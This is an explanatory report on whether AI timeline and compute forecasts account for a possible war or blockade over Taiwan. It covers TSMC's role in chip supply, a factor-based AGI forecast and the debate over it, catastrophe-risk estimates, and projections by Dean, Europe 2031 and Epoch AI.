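# How AI timeline models and scenarios treat the risk of war over Taiwan

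## Why a war over Taiwan matters to AI forecasts

Taiwan is a self-governing island off the south-east coast of China. Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, has most of its factories on the island. A report summarised by the Taipei Times (2026) found that nearly all of the world's AI computing power depends on TSMC. Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach a given level of ability has to make assumptions about the future supply of chips and so, knowingly or not, about whether Taiwan stays at peace.

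### How an AI chip is made

According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), large American companies do most AI chip design, with Nvidia first, followed by firms such as AMD and Broadcom, which helps data-centre operators like Google design their own chips. These companies own no factories that could make such chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips for other firms. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC, and Samsung of South Korea is the main alternative.

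Machines in the foundry's factory, or fab, build circuits layer by layer on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, then cut the wafer into separate dies. Foundries label each generation of the process with a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process from TSMC's 5 nm family. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that the next generation, Rubin, would probably move to 3 nm.

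A logic die, which does the arithmetic, is of little use for AI without fast memory right beside it. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with very wide connections to the processor. HBM is made by SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and by Micron, so the world depends more on South Korea than on Taiwan for this part.

Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calls CoWoS capacity a critical chokepoint. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron build the packaged chips into servers, and Taiwan is also central to server manufacturing, according to *Artificial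 Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

Taiwan is most dominant in logic-die fabrication and packaging. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90%, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, gives roughly the same figure for TSMC's share of advanced packaging. By comparison, the largest firm in high-bandwidth memory has a share of about 57%. The same paper places 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan itself, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC has since opened a fab in the United States. The market-research firm TrendForce gave TSMC a lower share, 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported. That figure covers all contract chipmaking, including older processes, so it doesn't measure TSMC's share of the advanced chips used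 for AI.

### What the Arizona fabs make now

TSMC's share of advanced chip production used to be nearly the same as Taiwan's. The two have begun to diverge because TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Phoenix, Arizona, where its first advanced US fab has run a 4 nm process in volume since late 2024. According to the City of Phoenix, the fab's yields (the fraction of dies that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan. By October 2025 the fab was ramping up production of wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Marquez (2025) reported in *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*.

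In July 2026 TSMC's Arizona fab produced its first Nvidia GB300 chips, a later Blackwell model. They then had to be flown to Taiwan because Arizona had no CoWoS plant to package them, according to Saleem (2026) in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, which draws on a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times. Until packaging moves too, making wafers in Arizona gives little protection against the loss of Taiwan. Some of the fab's output is also not for AI, such as the Apple chips covered in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

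TSMC's second Arizona fab, for 3 nm chips, is complete, and crews are installing its equipment. TSMC once planned to start production there in 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026), and on its October earnings call it narrowed that to the third quarter, as Zhang (张) reported in *台积电法说会*. The third fab should receive its equipment in September 2027, and the fourth was in site preparation in July 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 without announcing a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

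TSMC's whole Arizona programme, including two packaging plants, now stands at $265 billion, but the company is building more in Taiwan. According to Zhang's account of the October call, TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes one of the world's largest packaging bases, which is under construction in Chiayi county. Given these plans, Taiwan's share of finished AI chips looks unlikely to fall fast in the next few years, the period many AI forecasts cover.

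### Invasion, blockade and lesser pressure

In an invasion, China would land troops to seize Taiwan. In a blockade, it would cut off the island's sea and air traffic, which does not require landing troops. China could also apply lesser pressure, such as holding military exercises close to the coast or capturing a small outlying island. One of these actions can escalate into another. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay whose author disclaims any expertise on China, points out that frequent exercises could let China move quickly to a full blockade. Many forecasting questions count only an invasion, so they would still resolve "no" if a blockade alone stopped every shipment of chips.

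An invasion is the worst case for chip supply because everyone, including China, would lose Taiwanese production. According to the essay, a shooting war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing, whichever side caused the damage, and China would probably not gain much by capturing the rest, since a good part of TSMC's edge lies in what its engineers know and they might not cooperate.

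Replacing Taiwan's chipmaking capacity would be slow. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. Copying an existing process is somewhat faster. TSMC chose its Phoenix site in 2020 and had the first fab in volume production about four years later, but that was in peacetime and with its Taiwanese engineers available. Published guesses of the chip industry's recovery time range from 20 months to 15 years.

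A blockade could stop the supply of chips without damaging the fabs. Memory from Korea and wafers from Arizona could not get in for packaging, and finished chips could not get out. By Epoch AI's lead times, logic dies leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. If Taiwan's fabs stopped but packaging and exports continued, the dies already in process would keep shipments going for about four months. If a blockade closed the ports and airports, buyers would have only what had already left the island. Supply could resume once the blockade ended if the fabs were undamaged, but a recovery like this is much less likely after an invasion.

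Lesser pressure might change who gets the chips without reducing the total supply. The essay describes a possible settlement in which the United States loosens its export controls, or lets China have some of TSMC's technology, in exchange for calm. A forecaster who tracked only the world's total chip supply would miss the resulting shift in the balance between American and Chinese AI developers.

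### Why timeline models depend on chips

A timeline model is a quantitative model that gives dates or probabilities for the arrival of an AI milestone. The milestone might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, or something narrower, such as AI that takes over the coding at a leading AI company. Most of these models use compute, the processing power available for training and running AI systems, as an input. Developers have repeatedly built better systems by training them with more compute. They also need it to test new ideas and to run the AIs that now do part of the research. Compute is also easier to count than scientific insight. A common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

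The simplest such model estimates how much compute the milestone requires, then projects compute growth to find when that much will be available. Real models include better algorithms and other factors, but this simple version is enough to show where a war would enter the calculation. In April 2025 Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, and that the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold a year. The company's compute would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year.

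Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone requires ten times the computing power the company has today. At Dean's rate, the company gets there in about 1.9 years. If a war freezes the world's stock of chips after the first year, the company can grow only by taking a larger share, and reaching the milestone takes about 3.7 years in total, even if no data centre is damaged. A complete freeze is too harsh an assumption, since fabs in Korea, the United States and China would still add some chips. But a halt in production quickly has a large effect on a stock that grows this fast, because most of the chips in it are always new. In Dean's projection, 60 million of the 100 million H100e that exist at the end of 2027 were made that year.

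### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

A driver who tells a friend "I'll be there in 40 minutes if the bridge is open" has made a conditional forecast. If the bridge is closed, the forecast does not apply, so it was not wrong. But the friend is timing dinner and would rather have an all-things-considered forecast, which accounts for the chance that the bridge is closed.

Forecasters often report a median date for an AI milestone, and a one-in-ten chance of war over Taiwan may hardly move that date, even when the forecaster has weighed it carefully. Suppose a drive home takes 40 minutes, but on one evening in ten a bridge is shut and the detour adds an hour. The average drive then takes 46 minutes, but the median drive (the middle one when drives are ranked by length) still takes 40. Similarly, the risk of war mainly raises the chance that the milestone comes many years after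 the median. So a reader who sees only "median 2031" cannot tell whether the forecaster considered Taiwan, and has to look at the spread of dates or the accompanying text.

### Four ways to treat an outside shock

An outside shock is an event, such as a war, that a model does not generate from its own variables. A forecaster can handle it in one of four ways.

A forecaster can account for a war over Taiwan by estimating its probability and its effect on AI timelines. For example, a forecaster might see a 60% chance of AGI by some year if there is no war, a 30% chance if there is one, and a 20% chance of war. The overall chance of AGI by that year is then 0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. A cruder method multiplies the 60% by the 80% chance of peace, which gives 48% and assumes that a war would rule out AGI by that year. With either method, the forecaster needs to decide whether the chance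 of war is independent of AI progress. It may well not be, since fast progress could itself change China's reasons for attacking or waiting.

Forecasters can exclude a war by stating the condition "assuming no war over Taiwan." *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls this perfectly reasonable, as long as forecasters flag the condition clearly and, ideally, say how likely they think a war is. Without that estimate, readers who want to know what will happen must work out both the chance of war and its effect themselves.

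Forecasters can include a war in a written scenario. They can have China blockade Taiwan in a particular year and for a particular reason, then follow the consequences in detail that a probability can't convey. But a scenario describes only one of many possible paths, so readers can't infer how likely war is from whether the scenario includes one. The choice of cause also matters. According to the essay, most AI forecasts wrongly treat AI as the main cause of any conflict with China, when Beijing might move against Taiwan for other reasons before either side takes AGI seriously.

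If a forecast doesn't mention a war over Taiwan, the forecaster may have judged the risk negligible, included it in a wide range of dates, or never considered it. But a model that extends the recent trend in chip supply implicitly assumes continued peace there, because the trend comes entirely from years without such a war.

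## Forecasts that put a number on the war

Few forecasters estimate the probability of a war over Taiwan and use it to calculate when advanced AI will arrive. The clearest example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote in 2023 for the AI Worldviews Contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. At the time, Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had earlier advised chip companies on their supply chains.

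### Ten factors that multiply to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do most human work for less than $25 an hour, would exist by 2043. An AI that was too expensive to run or too uneven in its abilities would not qualify. Since human work includes physical work, the forecast depends on robots as well as software.

They listed ten things that would have to go right and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had gone right. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

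| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
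| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars, such as an invasion of Taiwan, do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have reached much the same conclusion if they had never considered Taiwan. The first five factors, which concern the technology and its supply, already bring the total down to 1.1%. Setting the war factor to 100%, which assumes that no war would interfere, would raise the final result from 0.40% to only about 0.57%. Setting only the running-cost factor to 100% would raise it to 2.5%.

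The same factor would take more percentage points off a higher forecast. A forecaster who put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 60%, assuming no derailing war, would multiply by 0.7 and get 42%. Whether anyone should borrow the factor this way depends on what went into it.

### From a war to a factor of 70%

The 70% is the chance that war does not delay transformative AGI past 2043. The chance of peace would be lower, since AGI could still arrive by then despite a war. To convert one probability into the other, a forecaster needs to estimate how a war would affect chip supply and how long that would delay AGI.

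Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a typical invasion to cut TSMC's output for AI drastically for many years. They wrote that TSMC made all of the world's advanced AI chips, so they expected an invasion to delay AI by years too. In the discussion under the essay, Sanders estimated the delay at a few years. He thought a delay of that length might have an even chance of pushing AI past the 2043 deadline if AI would otherwise have arrived in the five or ten years before it.

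A simple calculation gives the same result. If, without a war, transformative AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years before the 2043 deadline, a five-year delay pushes half of the possible arrival dates past it. If the possible dates are spread evenly over only the last five years, a delay of two and a half years has the same effect.

If half of all wars would cause AI to miss the deadline, a 30% chance of derailment implies a 60% chance of war by 2043. The 60% figure is reconstructed from Sanders's remark, and part of it would cover wars not fought over Taiwan. It looks high, but the authors assumed that war would be more likely in a world on course for transformative AGI. They also estimated a 10% chance of a severe depression over 20 years and a 95% chance of avoiding derailment by one, which likewise implies that about half of such depressions would derail AI.

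A later crowd forecast gives a rough check on the 60%. *Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, cites about 800 forecasters who put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 37%. If the risk stayed the same for a second decade, the chance of avoiding an invasion in both would be 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%, which also gives a 60% chance of war. The lead author's own ten-year estimate is 25%, which gives a 44% chance of war over 20 years. With the same even chance of missing the deadline if war occurs, the war factor would be 78% and the essay's final answer would be 0.45%.

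### Could Samsung and Intel replace TSMC?

One commenter thought it strange to treat TSMC as indispensable, because Samsung seemed only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for its leading chips. Samsung had also reached 3 nm first, although the commenter added that its yields were reportedly poor and that labels like "3 nm" were somewhat arbitrary.

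Sanders replied that the essay assumed a delay and that AGI was entirely feasible without TSMC. Nvidia would first have to bid for capacity at Samsung, which would have to work out how far it could get out of its existing contracts. Engineers would then have to adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern) and fix early manufacturing problems. Samsung would also need more fabs, because Apple and TSMC's other customers would want capacity too. Companies might delay investing in new fabs until they saw whether the conflict would escalate.

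Sanders gave two examples of how this could turn out. In 2023 Apple was making about $10 billion of profit a month, so Nvidia would probably not have outbid it for scarce capacity. By 2035 Nvidia might be the world's biggest chip designer and the dominant customer of both TSMC and Samsung. It could then outbid Apple, but it would gain little at Samsung, where its own chips would already fill the production lines. Growth in the AI industry could therefore make TSMC harder to replace.

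Sanders's list of steps omits advanced packaging, most of which the industry would also have to replace. A delay of years is therefore more plausible than the exchange alone suggests.

The commenter accepted that a delay of a couple of years could well make AI miss the deadline if most of the probability lay just before 2043. Someone who expected AGI much earlier could agree with Sanders about every step at Samsung and still give the war far less weight.

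### Are the factors really conditional?

Multiplying probabilities works only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier events have happened. If half of all days are cloudy and a quarter are rainy, a quarter are both, because it rains only on cloudy days. Multiplying a half by a quarter would give an eighth, which is too low. Several commenters suspected Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of a similar mistake. The two had anticipated this objection, and Sanders said that their 46% for chips and power was much higher than it would have been if they hadn't assumed progress on the earlier steps.

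Sanders and Allyn-Feuer were less careful with the war factor. One commenter pointed out that the fifth factor already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, after which Taiwan would probably matter much less. The commenter thought a 30% chance of derailment was reasonable if chip production stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but too high if the expansion was under way. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have relied too much on the current distribution of production.

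How much this lowers the risk depends on where companies build the new fabs. TSMC is still building mostly in Taiwan, so its production can grow a great deal without becoming much less vulnerable. A war before 2030 would come too early for most of the expansion to help. The objection is stronger for a war in the late 2030s, when other countries will have had time to build fabs.

The same commenter also saw a problem with the order of events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the first five factors only about a 1% chance of all coming true by 2043. If they did, the commenter argued, it would probably happen just before the deadline, leaving almost no time for a derailment, yet the last five factors imply a 62% chance of at least one. Sanders answered that the derailments would happen earlier, while the work was under way. The last five factors give the chance that a world otherwise on course for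 transformative AGI by 2043 stays on course.

On this reading the multiplication makes sense, but the war factor depends heavily on when AGI would have arrived without a war. If it would have arrived in 2042, almost any serious war before then would cause a miss, and an even chance of a miss may be too low. If it would have arrived in 2030, there is less time for a war to start, and even a five-year delay would end well before 2043. A forecaster who expects AGI early should therefore not multiply by the same 70%.

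The calculation also leaves out shocks that speed AI up. A war might prompt governments to spend heavily on a race for AGI. Another commenter guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The commenter put that chance higher for a war by about 2030 and close to zero for one in 2041.

The commenter who had questioned the order of events showed how much this could matter with the example of three possible accelerants: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive AGI, and an economic boom that drives up investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting a world back on course for 2043, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. The commenter offered these percentages only as illustrations and acknowledged that a world decades behind schedule would be hard to bring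 back. Sanders agreed that the essay had not given such events an explicit probability and that doing so would lead to much higher numbers. Leaving out the accelerants could therefore distort the result far more than misestimating the war risk.

### When a delay counts as a failure

Another objection was that war should not be listed as a separate event, because it is only one of many considerations that lengthen timelines. The 70% would then be just the ratio of the probability of AGI after considering war to the probability before. That is a fair description, but the ratio can still be correct. If there is a 60% chance of a war that halves the probability of meeting the deadline, the weighted average of the peacetime and wartime forecasts is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, times the peacetime forecast.

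A yes-or-no question about 2043 correctly counts arrival in 2044 as a failure, but it also treats a war that delays transformative AGI from 2042 to 2046 the same as one that stops it for good. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI much more likely after their deadline. They gave it a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders, asked about 2053, guessed 3%. A delay of a few years would hardly change the figure for 2100. To show how a war affects AI timelines, a forecaster would need to give probabilities for a series of years, with and without the war.

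### The war as a source of danger

McGuire and Ottinger estimate that the same war adds about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Of these, 0.9 points come from nuclear war and 0.6 from AI and biological risks. They cite estimates of the total risk of 20% from domain experts and 9% from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. The war would make up about 8% of the first total and 17% of the second.

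The nuclear risk is the product of three probabilities: a 37% chance of invasion (the crowd's estimate), a 50% chance that the United States intervenes (the lead author's), and a 5% chance that the resulting war turns nuclear. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put American intervention at 62%. Using the lead author's estimates throughout lowers the nuclear risk to 0.6%, and using the crowd's for the first two steps raises it to 1.1%.

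The 5% is a guess that mostly reflects the risk of accidents and uncontrolled escalation. For example, an American strike on China's anti-ship missiles might also destroy nuclear-armed ones, and each side could then misread the other's next move. The lead author did not choose a higher number because nuclear powers have often kept conventional wars limited or accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons. One of the estimates cited for comparison is a 6.7% chance that an event like the Cuban missile crisis escalates to nuclear war.

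For AI and biology, the danger comes from a breakdown in cooperation between the United States and China. McGuire and Ottinger start from a 10% risk of a catastrophe by 2100, 7% from AI and 3% from biology, which is roughly the average of the experts' and superforecasters' views. Using numbers they describe as made up, they assume that 40% of the risk is reducible, that three-quarters of this reduction would come through international coordination, and that 65% of that part depends on the United States and China. The two countries could therefore remove about 2 percentage points of risk together. If an invasion halted cooperation for about 25 of the 75 years to 2100, a third of that benefit would disappear, adding 0.64 points of risk.

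The two parts should not simply be added, because the nuclear figure includes the 37% chance of an invasion, whereas the 0.64 points assume that one has happened. Multiplying the 0.64 points by 37% as well gives 0.24 points and a total of about 1.2, rather than the published 1.5. The risk that an invasion would add once it had occurred is about 3.1 points, of which the nuclear part is 2.5.

Several commenters objected that the estimate leaves out the war's effect on chip supply, and one thought this effect probably mattered more than everything else. The loss of Taiwan's fabs might delay AI by a couple of years and give researchers more time to make it safe. But after the industry recovered, China might have a larger share of advanced chips, which could make the AI race closer and more dangerous. McGuire and Ottinger mention the possible benefit of a delay only in a footnote, as a strange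 thing to hope for, and do not include it in their total.

Including it could change the result considerably. If a delay reduced the 7% risk from AI by a tenth, it would remove 0.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.64 points that the loss of cooperation adds. A delay of a few years, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count as a failure, could then be a benefit. But a tighter race could cancel or outweigh that benefit, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

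### Other forecasts

A brief search found no other forecast, from 2026 or earlier, that states a probability of war over Taiwan and applies it to a date for AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives a reason to make one. It argues that when many people expected AI to take off in about 2027, they could reasonably ignore a war with causes unrelated to AI, because there was little time for one to start. The risk became more relevant once some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s. By the same reasoning, it becomes less relevant when forecasters move their dates earlier again, as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, did in its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update".

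*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), assumes dates for a war instead of giving a probability. A war destroys Taiwan in March 2026 in one scenario and in November 2026 in the other. The author estimates how much compute AI developers would have in each case, using the same growth rates as Dean. Both dates have passed without a war.

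## Projections of chip supply and computing power

That essay has to add the war separately because its growth rates come from Dean's forecast of the world's chip supply, which leaves war out. Timeline modellers use projections like Dean's as inputs, so if a chip supply forecast omits a risk, the AI dates based on it can easily omit that risk too.

### The *AI 2027* compute forecast

Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Most of that rise comes from improvements in chip efficiency (processing performance per unit of chip area) and growth in chip production (the total area of AI chips produced). Efficiency grows 1.35-fold a year and production grows 1.65-fold, for combined growth of 2.23-fold a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25.

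The efficiency rate continues a trend that Epoch AI had measured, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. The Rubin chip should perform about six times as many operations per second as the H100 on 2.4 times the die area, or 2.5 times as many per unit of area. That is an improvement of about 1.35-fold a year over three years. Much of the later gain comes from TSMC's move from a 4 nm to a 3 nm process, which Dean credits with a 1.7-fold improvement. The efficiency half of the forecast, which seems to be about chip design, therefore also depends on TSMC.

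Dean projected chip production from the supply of wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Wafers were plentiful because AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines in 2023, and Dean expected that share to stay below about 40% in 2027. Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. Dean expected raw capacity for both to double each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, so production would grow roughly 1.65-fold a year. After 2027, Dean expected wafers to run short and production growth to fall to about 1.25-fold a year.

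Dean mainly tracked TSMC and SK Hynix, the leaders in their markets, and expected the rest of the industry to follow similar trends. Dean also used Nvidia's chips to represent rival designs such as Google's TPUs, because progress in all of them depends on TSMC's manufacturing advances. This shortcut is sensible in peacetime, but in a war the same dependence would mean that an AI company could not escape the chip shortage by switching from Nvidia to Google.

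A war that closed the packaging plants would stop the supply of finished chips, and one that closed the fabs would also delay the new processes behind the efficiency gains. Dean projects a stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 and production of another 60 million in 2027. If a war in January 2027 removed TSMC's 90% share for the whole year and trapped the chips already in production, the industry would make 6 million, and the year would end with 46 million H100e instead of 100 million.

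Dean makes no such calculation. The text of the forecast never mentions Taiwan or a war, and its caveat that public information is "scarce and uncertain" is general. Dean considers international politics only when dividing the chips among countries, where poorly enforced American export controls, smuggling and China's own chipmaking keep China's share of use at about 13%. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that Chinese leaders contemplate an invasion or blockade in the story of *AI 2027*, but the supply projection has no scenario in which they go ahead.

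In a comment on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, one reader asked the *AI 2027* team for such a branch, with the compute forecast revised to reflect a war that costs the United States its chip supply and leaves China with about as much compute. Dean's numbers make the loss of supply easy to model. China could eventually reach parity, but a halt in Taiwan would not bring that about quickly unless the United States also lost chips it already had. China would start with about 5 million of the 40 million H100e. If American users have around 70%, or 28 million, China would need another 23 million to match them. That is almost as much as the whole world makes in 2026 in Dean's projection, and Dean puts Chinese chips about three years behind Nvidia's.

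### The *Europe 2031* compute forecast

Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026) built on the same work for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI economy. They count compute in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project had projected 435 GW by 2030. Juijn and colleagues expect slower growth, from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. On their account growth has already slowed from 3.4-fold a year to around 2.2-fold, and it will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. (Growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing power, because each generation of chips does more per watt.)

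The main constraint is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on wafers. Juijn and colleagues estimate that about 700 of them will exist by 2031, enough in theory to produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity goes to AI chips, the limit is 390 to 430 GW, which is above their forecast of 373 GW.

The forecast of 373 GW is between 87% and 96% of the limit. The calculation also treats machines in Taiwan the same as machines in Korea or Arizona. If the machines in Taiwan stopped early in the period, the limit would probably fall well below the forecast, unless chipmakers elsewhere gave AI much more than half of their capacity. Juijn and colleagues could have modeled a war by reducing the number of working machines, but their compute forecast does not mention Taiwan, TSMC or war.

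According to an earlier draft of the forecast, the final number is based on a then-unpublished AI Futures Project update that projected 300 GW for 2030. *Europe 2031* extended that projection by a year with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. This is a reasonable way to model an industry running into bottlenecks, but the curve bends gradually, so no choice of ceiling would reproduce a year in which most production suddenly stops.

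The omission matters more here than it does for Dean, because *Europe 2031* is about who controls compute. It divides the world's data centres among the United States (a bit under 70% in 2031), China (15%), Europe (5%) and everyone else (11%), but doesn't address where their chips come from. It also describes a scenario in which Europe raises its share to 15%, with most of the extra capacity arriving in 2030 and 2031. If a war stopped chip production in 2029, American companies would still have the chips they had already installed, but Europe would lose the most because its new data centres would be half-built and still waiting for chips.

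### Epoch AI's projections

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether the compute behind the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It considered limits from electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the unavoidable delays inside very large computations. It concluded that a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

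They projected that production of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with TSMC's packaging capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Their median estimate was enough manufacturing capacity for 100 million H100e of training compute, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Continuing the fourfold trend would take almost 20 million, so even the low end of the range was barely enough.

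Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which TSMC devotes all of its capacity at 5 nm and below to AI processors from then until 2030, and found that this would increase the possible compute about tenfold. It did not test an opposite case in which TSMC's output disappears. Its discussion of chip manufacturing repeatedly describes TSMC as the company that sets the pace, but does not mention Taiwan or a war.

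Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, mentions war. Its researchers extended current trends unless they saw an obvious reason for a break. A simple extrapolation made in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. They projected that installed computing capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year to 2030, and the compute for the largest training runs 4- to 5-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than installed capacity for a while because a single leading run used only about 2.5% of that capacity.

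The mention of war comes in the discussion of investment, where the researchers list regulation, an economic downturn "or even war" among the outside events that could upset spending. They give no probability for war and do not say how it would affect growth. They also treat it as a threat to companies' willingness to spend, whereas a war over Taiwan could leave companies with plenty of money and few chips to buy. The researchers argue that spending plans already support continued growth until 2028. Those plans are good evidence of demand, but they do not show that the fabs will be able to deliver.

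*AI in 2030* is also hard to classify as either a conditional or an all-things-considered forecast. It asks what will happen if current trends persist, which a reader could take to include peace in Taiwan. But it also predicts that growth will likely continue to 2030 and discusses the most credible reasons why it might not, including changes in investor sentiment, tighter regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. A forecast that considers what could break the trend should also consider Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, but the report never mentions Taiwan in its discussion of compute, investment and hardware.

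According to figures published in 2026, chip supply has matched or exceeded these projections. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, close to the stock of 18 million that Dean had projected. The stock tripled in 2025, and in May Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. That would bring it to around 60 million by the end of the year, 50% more than Dean's 40 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

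The May analysis also shows how far the leading companies could still grow if chip supply stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the total stopped growing and they took over everyone else's share, their compute would rise five- to sevenfold. That equals about 14 to 16 months of growth at fourfold a year, roughly OpenAI's recent pace. Epoch AI describes a milder version of this problem, in which the leading companies use up the available share and then have to wait for production. It considers limits on capital spending and chip industry capacity, but not a war.

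Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts a gradual slowdown. It argues that bigger models require new data centres and more fab capacity, which take longer to plan and build than renting a few chips, so investment grows more slowly. Long lead times would also worsen the effects of a war, because the industry would need the same slow construction to replace lost capacity.

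### Why a range around the growth rate does not cover a war

Some of these projections come with ranges, but the low end usually doesn't cover events such as wars. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. At 3.3-fold growth, a world that starts the year with 100 chips adds 230 more. If a war removes nine-tenths of the new chips, the world adds only 23, and the growth factor is 1.23, far below the interval's low end of 2.7.

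The interval narrows as more data arrive because it measures only how precisely the data determine the average growth rate, not how far a single year could depart from that average. Epoch AI's interval for growth in the training compute of leading language models, 4- to 6-fold a year around a central estimate of 5, has the same limitation.

The few peaceful years in the data are also weak evidence about the risk of war. If the risk were 4% a year, the chance of four years without war would still be about 85%. The absence of war since 2022 is therefore almost as likely with a serious risk as with none, and a statistical fit to those years cannot be used to distinguish the two.

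Whether a forecast range for chip supply should extend low enough to include a war depends on how far ahead the forecast is. A 90% interval leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, so it can properly exclude a disaster with less than a 5% chance. McGuire and Ottinger cite a crowd forecast that gives a 37% chance of an invasion within ten years. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance is about 4.5% over one year and 17% over four. An all-things-considered range for next year's chip supply could therefore leave out an invasion, but a range for 2030 could not.

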